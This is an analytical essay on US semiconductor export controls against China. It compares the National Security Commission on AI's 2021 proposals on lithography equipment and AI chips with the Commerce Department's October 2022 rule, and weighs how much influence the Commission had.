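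The *Blueprint for Action* cites Khan's paper for what lithography machines can do, so the Commission's staff had certainly read it by March. They did not credit it with the new threshold. The January draft appeared in the same month as the paper, so it is unclear whether the paper prompted the change or both reflect the same discussions. In July the Commission had promised to keep the threshold under review to avoid harming industry unnecessarily, which also suggests that cost was the motive.

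But the new number did not change the list of machines, and the Commission never said which immersion machines it covered. Khan's figure of $1.1 billion covers only equipment for production at 16 nm and below. If the allies refused to sell China any immersion machines, Chinese companies could not equip new 28 nm factories either, and would have no reason to buy etching and deposition machines for those factories. The sales at risk would then be closer to $7.5 billion.

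The change also casts doubt on the claim that these were the chips "most useful" for AI. The Commission made that claim for two very different thresholds and cited no evidence about AI workloads for either. The threshold looks more like a compromise between holding China back and protecting sales than a finding about what AI requires.

### Would lost sales starve research?

Toolmakers and chipmakers pay for much of their research out of sales, so losing sales to China could slow the innovation that the controls were meant to protect. In April 2021 Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said that ending all American semiconductor business with China would cost the United States $80 billion to $100 billion in sales and 125,000 jobs. According to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*, he attributed these estimates to the US Commerce Department. The estimates are for a complete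 break in the chip trade, which the Commission opposed, so they are weak evidence of what its narrower plan would cost.

Bown (2020), a trade economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, warned more broadly in *Export Controls* that controls that were too wide would encourage companies to move research and production out of the United States. Uncertainty could do damage even before any rule took effect, because companies might put off investment until they knew what they would be allowed to sell. Bown did not assess lithography controls specifically, and accepted that export controls can be the best way to deal with a genuine security threat.

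Khan and Flynn replied that global demand for chips does not depend on where they are made. If China built fewer factories, companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would build more and buy the machines that China could not. They cited Wennink's statement, made after the Dutch government withheld the EUV licence, that ASML would ship to other customers and countries. The Commission relied on the same reasoning when it presented its tax credit as compensation for toolmakers.

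The reply is convincing about chips but less so about machines. Chinese subsidies were paying for more factories than the market would have supported. Khan and Flynn found that state support equalled more than 40% of SMIC's revenue between 2014 and 2018, compared with about 1 to 3% for Intel, TSMC and Samsung. They also noted that by late 2018 China was buying more American chipmaking equipment than Taiwan, although Taiwan had more factory capacity. Some of that spending would have disappeared instead of moving elsewhere. Khan and Flynn accepted that toolmakers would lose money in the near term and proposed that the allies jointly fund research to help offset the losses.

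### Would foreign rivals take the business?

When one country imposes export controls alone, its companies can lose customers to foreign competitors. Khan, who favoured equipment controls, warned that broad American controls without allied support could lead to the decline of the American chip industry. Even a licence requirement that usually ended in approval could do harm, because customers might switch to foreign suppliers to avoid delays and the risk of refusal.

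The Commission made allied cooperation a condition of any new control, but getting the allies to agree was difficult. Bown pointed out that governments have to trust one another's motives, since a country can use security as a pretext for taking business from its allies. The Trump administration had given allies more reason for suspicion in 2018, when it cited national security to justify tariffs on their steel and aluminium.

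Khan suggested that the United States could win trust by restricting its own products at the same time. If it gave up sales of etching, inspection and other machines, the Dutch and Japanese would have less reason to suspect that it was protecting American companies at their expense. As a fallback if the Dutch refused, he suggested that the United States and Japan control other kinds of equipment without them. He thought this would be more complicated and might work for less time, because some of those machines are used for many nodes and China had better prospects of making its own.

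### Would China learn to make its own machines?

ASML's main objection was that controls would drive China to replace its foreign suppliers. In *Chipmaker CEO says Washington's anti-China tech blockade is a bad idea* (Cerulus, 2021), Wennink said that the Chinese would be able to do everything themselves within 15 years, and that European suppliers would then have lost their market. ASML had a commercial interest in making this argument, but others without one made similar points. Bown thought that American action against the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE might already have pushed Beijing towards a more aggressive industrial policy.

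In a footnote to its July 2020 memo, the Commission described how Huawei lost access to the Android operating system for its phones after the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019. Huawei sped up work on its own system, HarmonyOS, and one of its officials said in January 2020 that it would not return to Android even if Washington allowed it. The Commission used the case to support the second part of its test for new controls, which concerns how soon a rival could develop a substitute.

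One reply from supporters of the controls was that China was already trying to become self-sufficient and would continue whatever Washington did. But by 2017 a Chinese state chip fund had put about 65% of its first $12.7 billion into chip factories and only 8% into equipment and materials, according to Khan and Flynn, who took this as a sign that China was far from independence. The low spending on equipment also suggests that China had not yet tried very hard, perhaps because it could buy what it needed abroad. Export controls would remove that reason for holding back.

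Their stronger reply was that China might fail even if it tried harder. Khan and Flynn listed wasteful central planning, a shortage of experienced engineers, the complexity of the machines and the head start of established toolmakers as obstacles. Khan reported that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment was planning an immersion machine for 28 nm chips, but expected it to process wafers less than a third as fast as leading models. CSET estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines and might never succeed.

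Wennink's estimate of 15 years is not far from CSET's "at least a decade", although Wennink was talking about the whole industry and CSET about the machine that is hardest to build. The dispute was mostly over whether a delay of that length justified the drawbacks of export controls. It could for a government that feared Chinese military AI in the 2020s, but not for a company that hoped to sell machines in China in the 2030s and beyond.

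Khan saw another risk in starting with lithography alone, as the Commission proposed, because China could concentrate its subsidies on that one technology while still importing everything else. He argued that banning all the machines China could not make would force it to develop many kinds at once, and might persuade it to keep buying chips instead.

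## How closely did the October 2022 rule match the proposals?

On 7 October 2022, nineteen months after the Commission's final report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced new restrictions on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, set out in full in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS used the same 16 nm threshold and policy of presumptive denial as the Commission. But it applied them mainly to American machines and did not restrict the Dutch and Japanese immersion scanners that the Commission had prioritized. It also blocked sales of AI chips that the Commission had wanted American companies to keep selling.

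BIS issued the restrictions as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. The equipment controls applied immediately, the limits on Americans' services from 12 October, and the controls on AI chips from 21 October. The Commission had urged BIS to use the Export Control Reform Act's procedure for emerging and foundational technologies. BIS chose not to because that procedure includes a comment period and it saw an "urgent need" to act. The Commission had also wanted outside technical committees to review new rules on emerging technology before they took effect. The published text does not mention such a review.

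### Eleven kinds of deposition machine

The rule's list-based control on equipment is a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 3B090. It covers eleven kinds of deposition machine and the parts, software and technical information specific to them. Most of these machines lay down the cobalt, tungsten and other metals that connect a chip's transistors.

Making advanced chips requires filling very narrow holes with metal. If the metal closes over the top of a hole before the bottom is full, it leaves a gap that impedes the current. BIS defined some of the machines on its list by their ability to avoid this problem. One item covers equipment that can fill a hole with tungsten or cobalt, leaving no gaps, when the hole is less than 40 nm wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide. An exporter can check a machine against this definition without knowing who will use it. The Commission had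 not provided a similar definition for immersion scanners.

The eleven kinds of equipment are useful only for advanced chips and had no foreign substitutes, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Exporters needed a licence to send any of this equipment to anyone in China, even a factory that made older chips.

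The new list, entry 3B090, does not include lithography, etching or inspection machines. EUV scanners were already on the Commerce Control List under another entry. Plasma etchers stayed in a lower tier, entry 3B991, where BIS required licences only for exports to a few destinations such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. The omitted etching machines include atomic layer etching tools, the Commission's one example of equipment to restrict later.

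### Control by factory

BIS dealt with other equipment through an end-use control. Anyone exporting goods subject to US export law needed a licence if they knew that the goods would help to develop or make chips at a factory in China that produced any of the following:

- logic chips (the kind that process data) at the 16 nm or 14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less
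- NAND, the flash memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more

Chipmakers call the same generation both "16 nm" and "14 nm". Most of them adopted non-planar transistors at about that generation. In these transistors, the channel that carries the current stands up from the surface of the wafer instead of lying flat. Including the transistor design makes the threshold harder to evade, because a company can rename its process but cannot pass off a non-planar transistor as a planar one. The half-pitch of a DRAM chip is half the distance at which its finest lines repeat, so an 18 nm half-pitch means the lines repeat every 36 nm. NAND makers stack memory cells in layers, and more layers store more data in the same area.

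The Commission had given no threshold for memory chips. Its lithography restriction would also have done less to slow NAND production, which advances more by adding layers than by printing finer lines and so depends heavily on deposition and etching.

If a factory made any of these chips, the control applied to every item under US jurisdiction sent to it, from an etching machine to a spare valve. An exporter that could not find out what a factory made still needed a licence to send it chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technical information.

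The test applied to each factory separately, so the control could cover some of a company's factories and not others. In CSIS's example, SMIC's 14 nm factories faced presumptive denial for all American equipment, while its 28 nm factories could still get etchers and other machines used for many nodes, but not the eleven listed kinds of deposition machine. The 28 nm factories still needed licences for American goods, because SMIC was on the Entity List.

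The Commission had not solved the problem of separating advanced machines from ordinary ones. BIS avoided it by basing the control on what the factory makes. The weakness is that the exporter has to know what the factory makes, and the factory can change that after delivery. A company could equip a 28 nm line with American etchers and later use some of them for 14 nm chips. The Commission had warned that end-use controls would not stop a determined adversary and had recommended one only for AI chips, but BIS relied on one for most chipmaking equipment.

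BIS also required exporters to get a licence for any American item that they knew would help to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China, including ordinary etchers and their parts. This went well beyond the Commission's proposals. Apart from withholding EUV components, the Commission had proposed nothing to hinder Chinese companies trying to build immersion scanners, etchers or deposition machines. Those companies were the most likely long-term source of replacements for equipment that the allies refused to sell.

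### Americans' services

US export law mostly governs goods, software and technical information. It largely doesn't cover a Dutch machine with little American content, though it can still apply to an American engineer who maintains the machine. BIS therefore restricted the activities of "US persons", a term that covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. They now needed a licence to ship foreign-made items to a Chinese factory that made any of the three kinds of advanced chip, to help anyone else ship them, or to service them there. For foreign machines that fitted the descriptions in 3B090, they needed a licence whatever the factory made.

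BIS based this on a power to stop Americans from supporting foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Previously the power had generally applied only when people knew they were contributing to such a programme. BIS argued that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries made the connection harder to see, and gave notice that work on advanced chips could count as support. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) calls this judgement novel.

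BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that, in response to the rule, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had pulled employees out of China's leading memory chipmaker by 19 October, and ASML had told its American staff to stop servicing customers in China. The Commission had not proposed any limit on services.

### Chinese-owned and foreign-owned factories

BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for the listed deposition machines, goods under the end-use control and Americans' services. It made an exception for chip factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or in a country on one of two lists of trusted partners. Officials would review applications for those factories case by case, considering the level of technology, the factory's customers and its plans for complying with the rules.

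CSIS notes that the Commerce Department soon afterwards gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorizations to keep buying American equipment for their advanced factories in China. In February 2023, Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce, said the department would probably limit how far those factories could advance.

The Commission had proposed no such exception. Its plan would in principle have kept a South Korean company from getting an immersion scanner for its factory in China. BIS's version is better suited to holding back Chinese companies without punishing allied firms that had already built factories there. But it leaves more advanced production in China, where the government could pressure the firms that run it.

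The exception did not extend to toolmaking. If an American or Japanese toolmaker had parts made in China, license applications to export American components for that work still faced a presumption of denial. The exception also did not help exporters who could not establish what a factory made.

BIS also ruled out the usual exemption that lets exporters send replacement parts without a licence, so a Chinese 14 nm factory could no longer count on American parts for machines it had lawfully bought years before. The Commission had hoped to make repairs harder but had listed only EUV components, whereas BIS cut off parts for American machines that Chinese factories were using every day.

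The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to lead to about 1,700 extra licence applications a year. It attributed 1,600 of them to advanced chips and computers and only about 80 to chipmaking equipment and related services. The equipment figure is probably lower partly because few companies make or buy these machines, and partly because exporters have little reason to apply when they expect a refusal.

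### AI chips and supercomputers

The new entry for AI chips, 3A090, sets two limits, and it covers a chip only if the chip reaches both. First, the chip must be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Second, its computing speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must come to at least 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives two examples of chips exactly at the second limit:

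- 600 trillion operations a second × 8 bits = 4,800
- 300 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 4,800

The multiplication puts different chips on a common scale, because a chip can usually do more operations a second on shorter numbers. Connection speed matters because developers train large AI models on many chips at once. But the entry covered only chips that reached both limits, so a chip with a slower connection fell outside it however fast it computed. As Allen and Goldston describe, the American chip designer Nvidia kept selling slightly weaker chips to Chinese customers, and BIS tightened the rules in October 2023.

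For chips that reached both limits, BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for every buyer in China, including foreign-owned ones. It used a new direct product rule to cover chips made abroad with American technology. As a result, foreign manufacturers such as TSMC could no longer make these chips for Chinese designers and ship them to China without an American licence.

BIS applied a separate end-use control to chips and computers for Chinese supercomputers. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 million billion calculations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, or twice as many in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). It also extended the restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List to more foreign-made goods. These organizations included seven national supercomputing centres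 and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

BIS shared the Commission's concern about surveillance and mentioned it alongside nuclear weapons and missile design. But BIS did not adopt the Commission's proposed certificate or quarterly sales reports, and it needed them less once it planned to refuse most sales.

BIS also dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers, on which the Commission's approach depended. This closed one gap in the Commission's plan, because a military supplier could no longer get the best chips by posing as a commercial customer. But it also removed the plan's main benefit, the leverage Washington would have gained from continued sales.

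The United States kept some of that leverage, because ordinary processors for phones, laptops and office servers fell well below the limits and Chinese companies could keep importing them for civilian use. Flynn had recommended controlling equipment first, but for the chips that mattered most to AI, BIS restricted the chips and the machines for making substitutes at the same time.

### Provision by provision

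The table compares the rule with the equipment and AI chip proposals in the Commission's *Blueprint for Action*.

| Provision | Commission, March 2021 | Rule of October 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | High-end equipment for advanced chips, above all lithography | Factories in China that make advanced logic or memory chips, and toolmaking in China | Exceeded |
| Threshold | 16 nm and below | Logic chips at 16/14 nm and below or with non-planar transistors, plus limits for memory | Matched |
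| Licensing policy | Presumptive denial for all of China | Presumptive denial, with case-by-case review for many foreign-owned chip factories | Matched for Chinese-owned factories |
| Machines covered | EUV scanners and their specialized components, and advanced immersion scanners | Eleven kinds of deposition machine, and all American equipment for advanced factories | Absent for immersion scanners |
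| Order of steps | Lithography first, other machines possibly later | Other machines first | Reversed |
| Role of allies | Agreement with the Netherlands and Japan before the United States considers further controls | The United States acts alone and then seeks agreement | Reversed |
| AI chips | Sales continue, with certificates and quarterly reports | Presumptive denial above set performance limits | Reversed |
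| People and services | No restriction | Americans need a licence to supply or service foreign equipment at advanced factories | Exceeded |

The October 2022 rule closely matched the commission's proposals on two points. Both set the threshold for logic chips at 16 nm, and both would have officials refuse export license applications by default. Khan's January 2021 paper also included a 16 nm option, so officials did not necessarily get the number from the commission.

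The largest gap between the rule and the proposals is the rule's omission of immersion scanners. A scanner built in the Netherlands comes under US export law only if it has enough controlled American content or if a direct product rule covers it. The new direct product rules covered chips and computers. In its introduction to the rule, BIS describes one of them as also covering foreign goods used in Chinese chip production, but the operative text does not include those goods.

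ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said on 19 October that the restrictions did not change the rules for lithography equipment shipped from the Netherlands (Smith, Investing.com, 2022). ASML expected only an indirect effect, on about 5% of its order backlog.

The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its equipment controls a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) confirms that the new version restricted some immersion scanners for a limited number of advanced factories. Immersion scanners still faced looser limits than EUV machines in June 2026, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

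### The order of steps and the Commission's own test

BIS issued the rule without waiting for an agreement with the Dutch and Japanese, and the published rule does not mention the assessment of existing controls that the Commission had wanted first. CSIS says that the United States consulted key allies beforehand but moved first because Chinese chipmakers were rushing to buy machines before controls arrived, and because Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Khan had suggested in 2021 that the United States could win allies' trust by showing this.

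The allies did not immediately adopt similar rules. In December 2022 the United States was still urging the Netherlands to do so, Euronews (2022) reported. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said her country would not simply accept the American restrictions and was consulting other European and Asian governments, according to the South China Morning Post's *Netherlands won’t summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*. The three countries reached an understanding in late January 2023, less than four months after the rule.

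The Commission's three-part test required coordination with key allies, but only those "also capable of producing the given technology". If CSIS is right that the eleven kinds of deposition machine had no foreign substitutes, there were no such allies, and the list-based control met this requirement even though the United States acted alone. The control also did well on the requirement to aim at chokepoints.

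The end-use control matched the proposals much less closely. It covered every American product, including many that allied companies also made. A Chinese factory that could not buy an etcher from Lam Research, for example, could try to buy one from Tokyo Electron. An American official quoted by Allen and Goldston acknowledged that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join.

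CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. By that estimate, a four-month gap was a tolerable risk, but a permanent one would have defeated the policy. BIS published no estimate of its own, although the Commission's test called for one.

The test also called for controls that would hurt the competitor more than American industry. Wennink, quoted by Euronews, said that China accounted for about 15% of ASML's sales, compared with 25% and sometimes more than 30% at American toolmakers. He cited the figures to argue that ASML had already sacrificed enough, but they also suggest that the American companies had more to lose. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that unilateral controls drove Chinese factories to replace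 American machines with Chinese ones and with those of other foreign suppliers. Applied Materials helped to pay for their report and had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Commission's test was meant to prevent this same danger.

### One order under both sets of rules

Suppose that in late October 2022 a Chinese-owned factory that is not on the Entity List makes 14 nm logic chips and wants to expand. It orders a plasma etcher from Lam Research and an immersion scanner from ASML, and asks for an American engineer to maintain its scanners. To apply the Commission's plan to this case, assume that all three governments have adopted the first step and that the Netherlands has put this scanner model on its control list.

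| Order | Commission's plan | Rule of October 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American etcher | No licence needed, unless Washington restricts etchers later | US licence needed, with presumptive denial |
| Dutch immersion scanner | Dutch licence needed, with presumptive denial | No Dutch licence needed, and no US licence if the American content is low enough |
| American engineer | No licence needed | US licence needed, with presumptive denial |

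Under the Commission's plan, the factory gets the etcher and the engineer but not the scanner. It can keep making 14 nm chips with its existing scanners, which the engineer can help keep running. It cannot get more scanners or replace those that wear out, so production would level off and then decline over some years.

The October 2022 rule has almost the opposite result. ASML can deliver the scanner and send a Dutch engineer to maintain it, but Lam Research cannot deliver the etcher. This is a serious problem for the factory, because making 14 nm chips with an immersion scanner takes multiple patterning, which requires extra etching. The rule also affects production much sooner, because the American etching, deposition and inspection machines already in the factory lose their supply of American parts. The limit on services applies only to foreign-made items, but an engineer visiting to repair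 an American machine would need a licence for any parts or technical information provided to the factory.

If Tokyo Electron offered a suitable etcher with little enough American content, the factory could buy that instead without breaking any American or Japanese rule then in force. The factory would then have the two machines and the maintenance it wanted, and Lam Research would have lost a sale.

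If a South Korean company owned the factory, BIS would review the etcher and the engineer's work case by case, but the Commission's plan would still presume denial for the scanner. If a Chinese-owned factory made only 28 nm chips, and the suppliers knew this, the October 2022 rule would not stop any of the three orders. The Commission's plan might still block the scanner, depending on whether the three governments had restricted all immersion machines or only the more advanced models.

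Together, the two sets of restrictions would stop all three of the original 14 nm factory's orders. The factory could still buy an etcher from Tokyo Electron unless Japan also restricted etching machines, a step the Commission had left for later.

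## Did the Commission influence the October 2022 rule?

The rule closely matches the Commission's proposals in two ways, the 16 nm threshold and presumptive denial, but these matches are weak evidence of influence because neither idea was unique to the Commission. BIS had applied presumptive denial to Fujian Jinhua in 2018, and members of Congress were asking for a 16 nm threshold around the time the Commission adopted one. Officials' accounts of how they wrote the rule are better evidence, and they suggest that the Commission did influence it, but more through its staff and the research it shared with Georgetown than through its final report.

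### What happened in 2021

President Biden never signed the Commission's draft executive order, which would have required the State Department to hold a meeting with the Netherlands and Japan within 180 days. There is no public sign that the department held one. The nearest equivalent came in January 2023, three months after the American rule. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately in Washington that month.

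Members of Congress took up the proposal sooner. On 18 March 2021, 17 days after the Commission submitted its final report, Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul wrote to the new commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2021). ASML had just extended an agreement to sell SMIC deep ultraviolet machines, the class that includes immersion scanners. Rubio and McCaul wanted Raimondo to persuade the Dutch to block the sales and to negotiate a wider agreement with allies, and they cited the Commission in support. They also noticed that the Wassenaar Arrangement had dropped controls on these machines in 2014, which the Commission had missed, so they suggested adding the machines to the American list of foundational technologies.

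But Rubio and McCaul had started before the Commission finished. In December 2020 they asked the Commerce Department to use the direct product rule to keep foreign chipmaking equipment containing American technology from SMIC. They also asked Raimondo's predecessor to move the threshold in SMIC's Entity List terms from 10 nm to 16 nm, and to cover anything "capable of producing" such chips. They must have made this second request after BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 and before the Trump administration left office in January, so within weeks of the Commission's January draft, which was the first to include its 16 nm figure.

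McCaul and Senator Tom Cotton sent Raimondo another letter on 13 April, calling for limits on sales of chip design software rather than factory machines. *US China hawks seek to cut sales of chipmaking tools to Beijing* (Freifeld, 2021) described the software as chipmaking tools. The full letter appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Cotton Ask Administration to Restrict Sale of Chip-Making Software to China*. The lawmakers were responding to a Washington Post report that a Chinese company, Phytium, had used American software to design chips for supercomputers at a military hypersonics centre. They wanted to require licences for all sales of such software to Chinese-controlled buyers. They also wanted a direct product rule to stop any factory with American machines from making chips at 14 nm or below for a Chinese designer without a licence.

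Cotton and McCaul did not mention the Commission, and their proposal was much harsher than the certificates the Commission proposed for AI chips. It was closer to BIS's October 2022 controls on AI chips, which extended the method used against Huawei to all of China. However, BIS restricted chips based on their performance, whereas Cotton and McCaul had proposed restricting them by process node.

The White House published its review of American supply chains on 8 June. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force* (2021), Biden had ordered the review on 24 February. That was five days before the Commission submitted its final report. Officials recommended that the United States and its allies coordinate export controls on critical chipmaking equipment. But the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Biden Administration Supply Chain Reports Deeper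 Dive 3* (2021) points out that they did not propose any specific control. They did identify American strengths in etching, doping, deposition and polishing machines.

The review also treated dependence as a risk to the United States, whereas the Commission had mostly seen it as an advantage. American chipmakers' reliance on Chinese customers gave Beijing leverage over Washington, according to passages quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Recommended by White House* (2021). Micron, for example, had earned 57% of its revenue in China.

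In July 2021, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan told a summit held by the Commission that "quieter initiatives" on export controls would speed up in the months ahead, but he said nothing about chipmaking equipment (Sullivan, 2021, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). His silence is poor evidence that he had rejected the proposal, because officials were deliberately hiding the scale of their plans from China, according to *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis, 2026). That study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, is based partly on interviews with former officials.

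Work inside the government was much further along than the public record showed. The Wire China reports that future officials had instructions to start on equipment controls as early as the transition, before Biden took office on 20 January 2021. Chivvis found that the technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy and defence staff, had settled on an approach by the summer. They set it out in an internal strategy paper, which the council's cabinet-level committee approved. A first plan for the controls was ready by late 2021.

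These dates show that the Commission's final report in March was not what first led officials to consider equipment controls. The Commission's earlier work could still have influenced them, since it had recommended such controls in a July 2020 memo.

### The year of delay

Arguments between departments then delayed the plan for most of a year. Chivvis describes the NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy Departments on one side, and the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative on the other. All accepted some controls but disagreed about how far to go. Treasury officials doubted that the United States could slow China much. They preferred to keep China dependent on American technology, to give Washington leverage in later negotiations over AI.

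The Commission had made a similar argument about leverage, but only for chips. Its position was therefore closer to the Treasury's on chips and to the NSC's on chipmaking machines. Biden sided with the NSC, a decision that went against the part of the Commission's case that depended on continued chip sales.

The dispute also concerned SMIC. In January 2022 Senators Hagerty and Cotton (2022) welcomed news reports that the administration was considering tighter controls on the company at the request of the Defense and State Departments. They also asked Raimondo about reports that her department was blocking the effort, according to Euronews (2022). Raimondo told a hearing that she had not seen the senators' letter but shared their concern. In March Rubio and McCaul (2022) were still calling the Commerce Department's licensing policy for SMIC ineffective.

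Meanwhile, American officials were making the Commission's main request to the Dutch. Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, discussed ASML's sales of older machines on a visit in late May and early June 2022 (BNN Bloomberg, 2022). He reportedly asked the Dutch to block sales of immersion scanners, according to Stratfor's *To Slow China's Semiconductor Sector, US Eyes More Export Bans*. Graves also visited ASML and met Wennink. The Dutch trade journalist van Gerven (2022) thought nobody should be surprised by the American requests, given what the Commission had recommended a year earlier.

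With this visit, Washington sought an agreement on lithography first, as the Commission had wanted, and it acted alone when the talks dragged on. The Wire China reports that officials wanted to move before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100, its most powerful AI chip, which was about to enter full production. Officials therefore seem to have reversed the Commission's order of steps more out of impatience than because they disagreed with it.

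The Commerce Department had also begun to restrict American toolmakers before it published the rule. In 2022 it sent letters telling Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research that they needed licences to supply Chinese factories making chips below 14 nm. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and BIS can send one without issuing a regulation. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. In October BIS put similar restrictions into a rule for all exporters. The Commission had left most of the toolmakers' products for a later step, so the letters to the toolmakers were probably not based on its report.

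China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after a visit by House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, helped determine the rule's timing. One official told Chivvis that China's reaction had allowed the administration to "pull the trigger". The exercises had little effect on the rule's content, because the plan was already many months old.

### The people who moved into government

Four people connect the Commission and the Georgetown centre, CSET, to the Biden administration:

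| Person | Earlier role | Role under Biden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | Member of the Commission and founding director of CSET | Deputy assistant to the president on technology and national security, working across the NSC and the White House science office |
| Tarun Chhabra | Researcher at CSET | NSC senior director for technology and national security |
| Chris McGuire | The Commission's director of research, on loan from the State Department | Member of the NSC technology team |
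| Saif Khan | Researcher at CSET | Joined the administration by 2021 and helped to design the controls |

Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and secured the cooperation of the departments involved. ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* gives a more senior White House title, deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security. Chhabra later became head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic.

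McGuire is the most direct link. He led research on the Commission's staff but was not one of its 15 members. At the NSC, according to Chivvis, he and Chhabra worked with the international economics team to identify the chokepoints in chip production and the legal means of using them. McGuire had worked on much the same question at the Commission.

Matheny's career is harder to interpret because he belonged to both the Commission and Georgetown. If he argued for equipment controls in the White House, he could have been drawing on his work at either, and no published account attributes a particular provision to him. Khan wrote the Georgetown papers that the Commission cited and then worked on the controls himself, so his ideas could have reached the rule without going through the Commission.

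The appointments also do not prove that these people changed the policy. A president who already wanted tougher controls would hire people who had argued for them. The instruction to start work during the transition suggests that someone senior was interested before the new staff had settled in. But the long dispute with the Treasury and Commerce Departments shows that the outcome was open, and officials who had a detailed plan and understood the supply chain well had an advantage in that dispute.

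### Sullivan gives up the two-generation lead

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, Sullivan spoke at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, the private organization that Schmidt had set up to continue the Commission's work. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in certain key technologies, but that for technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

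He was discarding the Commission's stated goal in front of its successor, but he called it a longstanding premise of American export controls and did not attribute it to the Commission. The Commission had evidently taken an existing rule of thumb, which officials called "n-2", and applied it to chips. Schmidt and colleagues had also asked for a lead of "at least" two generations, so a larger lead did not contradict their testimony, but two generations no longer counted as enough.

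According to Chivvis, officials made the change because they expected that China could combine many older chips to match the computing power of newer ones, especially if it was willing to ignore the cost and electricity use. A two-generation lead would then make Chinese AI more expensive but not necessarily less capable. The NSC staff also assumed that AI would improve greatly as computing power grew, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later.

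The Commission's 16 nm threshold fits the new aim better than it fit the Commission's own goal of a two-generation lead, because a fixed threshold makes sense only if the government wants the gap to grow. If controls at that threshold worked perfectly and held Chinese factories at the 28 nm node, those factories would be four generations behind when the best factories made 5 nm chips, five behind at 3 nm and six behind at 2 nm. To keep the gap at two generations, Washington would have had to keep loosening the controls as the best factories advanced.

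Unlike the Commission's aim, Sullivan's aim of a lead "as large as possible" sets no point at which controls are sufficient, so officials have no way to decide that another control would do more harm than good. Former officials told The Wire China that Biden urged his staff to keep the China controls narrow, but that is difficult to do while pursuing the largest possible lead.

### Persuasion, shared research or momentum

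There are three plausible explanations for the resemblance between the rule and the Commission's proposals. The Commission may have persuaded the government. Both may have drawn on the Georgetown research. Or the measures of the Trump years may have been leading towards such a rule anyway. Comparing the rule's main features with what each of these sources offered helps to separate them:

| Feature of the October 2022 rule | The Commission | Georgetown papers | US measures of 2018–2020 |
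| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 nm threshold | Yes | One of Khan's four options | No, 10 nm for SMIC |
| Presumptive denial for equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Fujian Jinhua and, in part, SMIC |
| Equipment controls on all of China | Yes | Yes | Only for EUV, through Dutch licensing |
| Restrictions on machines other than lithography | Possibly later | Yes | Yes, for particular companies |
| Direct product rule for foreign-made chips | No | Yes, as a possible method | Yes, for Huawei |
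| Near-total ban on the best AI chips | No | No, except for military and similar uses | Only for Huawei, as part of a wider chip ban |

Nothing in the rule appears only in the Commission's column. The Commission's more distinctive ideas, such as certificates for AI chip sales and a State Department meeting with a deadline, did not become policy. If officials had worked from its report, some of these ideas would probably have been adopted, at least in altered form.

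The Georgetown papers explain more of the rule than the Commission's proposals do, including a part that differs from those proposals. Khan set out separate options for controlling lithography alone, controlling other equipment chokepoints without lithography, and controlling all chipmaking equipment. The Commission's first step resembles the lithography option, while the BIS rule is closer to Khan's fallback, the option without lithography. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since Khan helped design the controls, although any government that could not yet control Dutch lithography scanners would have had few other choices.

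But the research does not explain the ban on AI chips, since Khan and Flynn had wanted civilian chip sales to continue. The Wire China calls the chip controls a critical extension of the original equipment plan, which suggests that officials went beyond the papers after they entered government. The NSC's belief in the value of computing power better explains the ban. Chivvis notes that NSC staff had informal contacts with leading AI companies as they assessed the risks.

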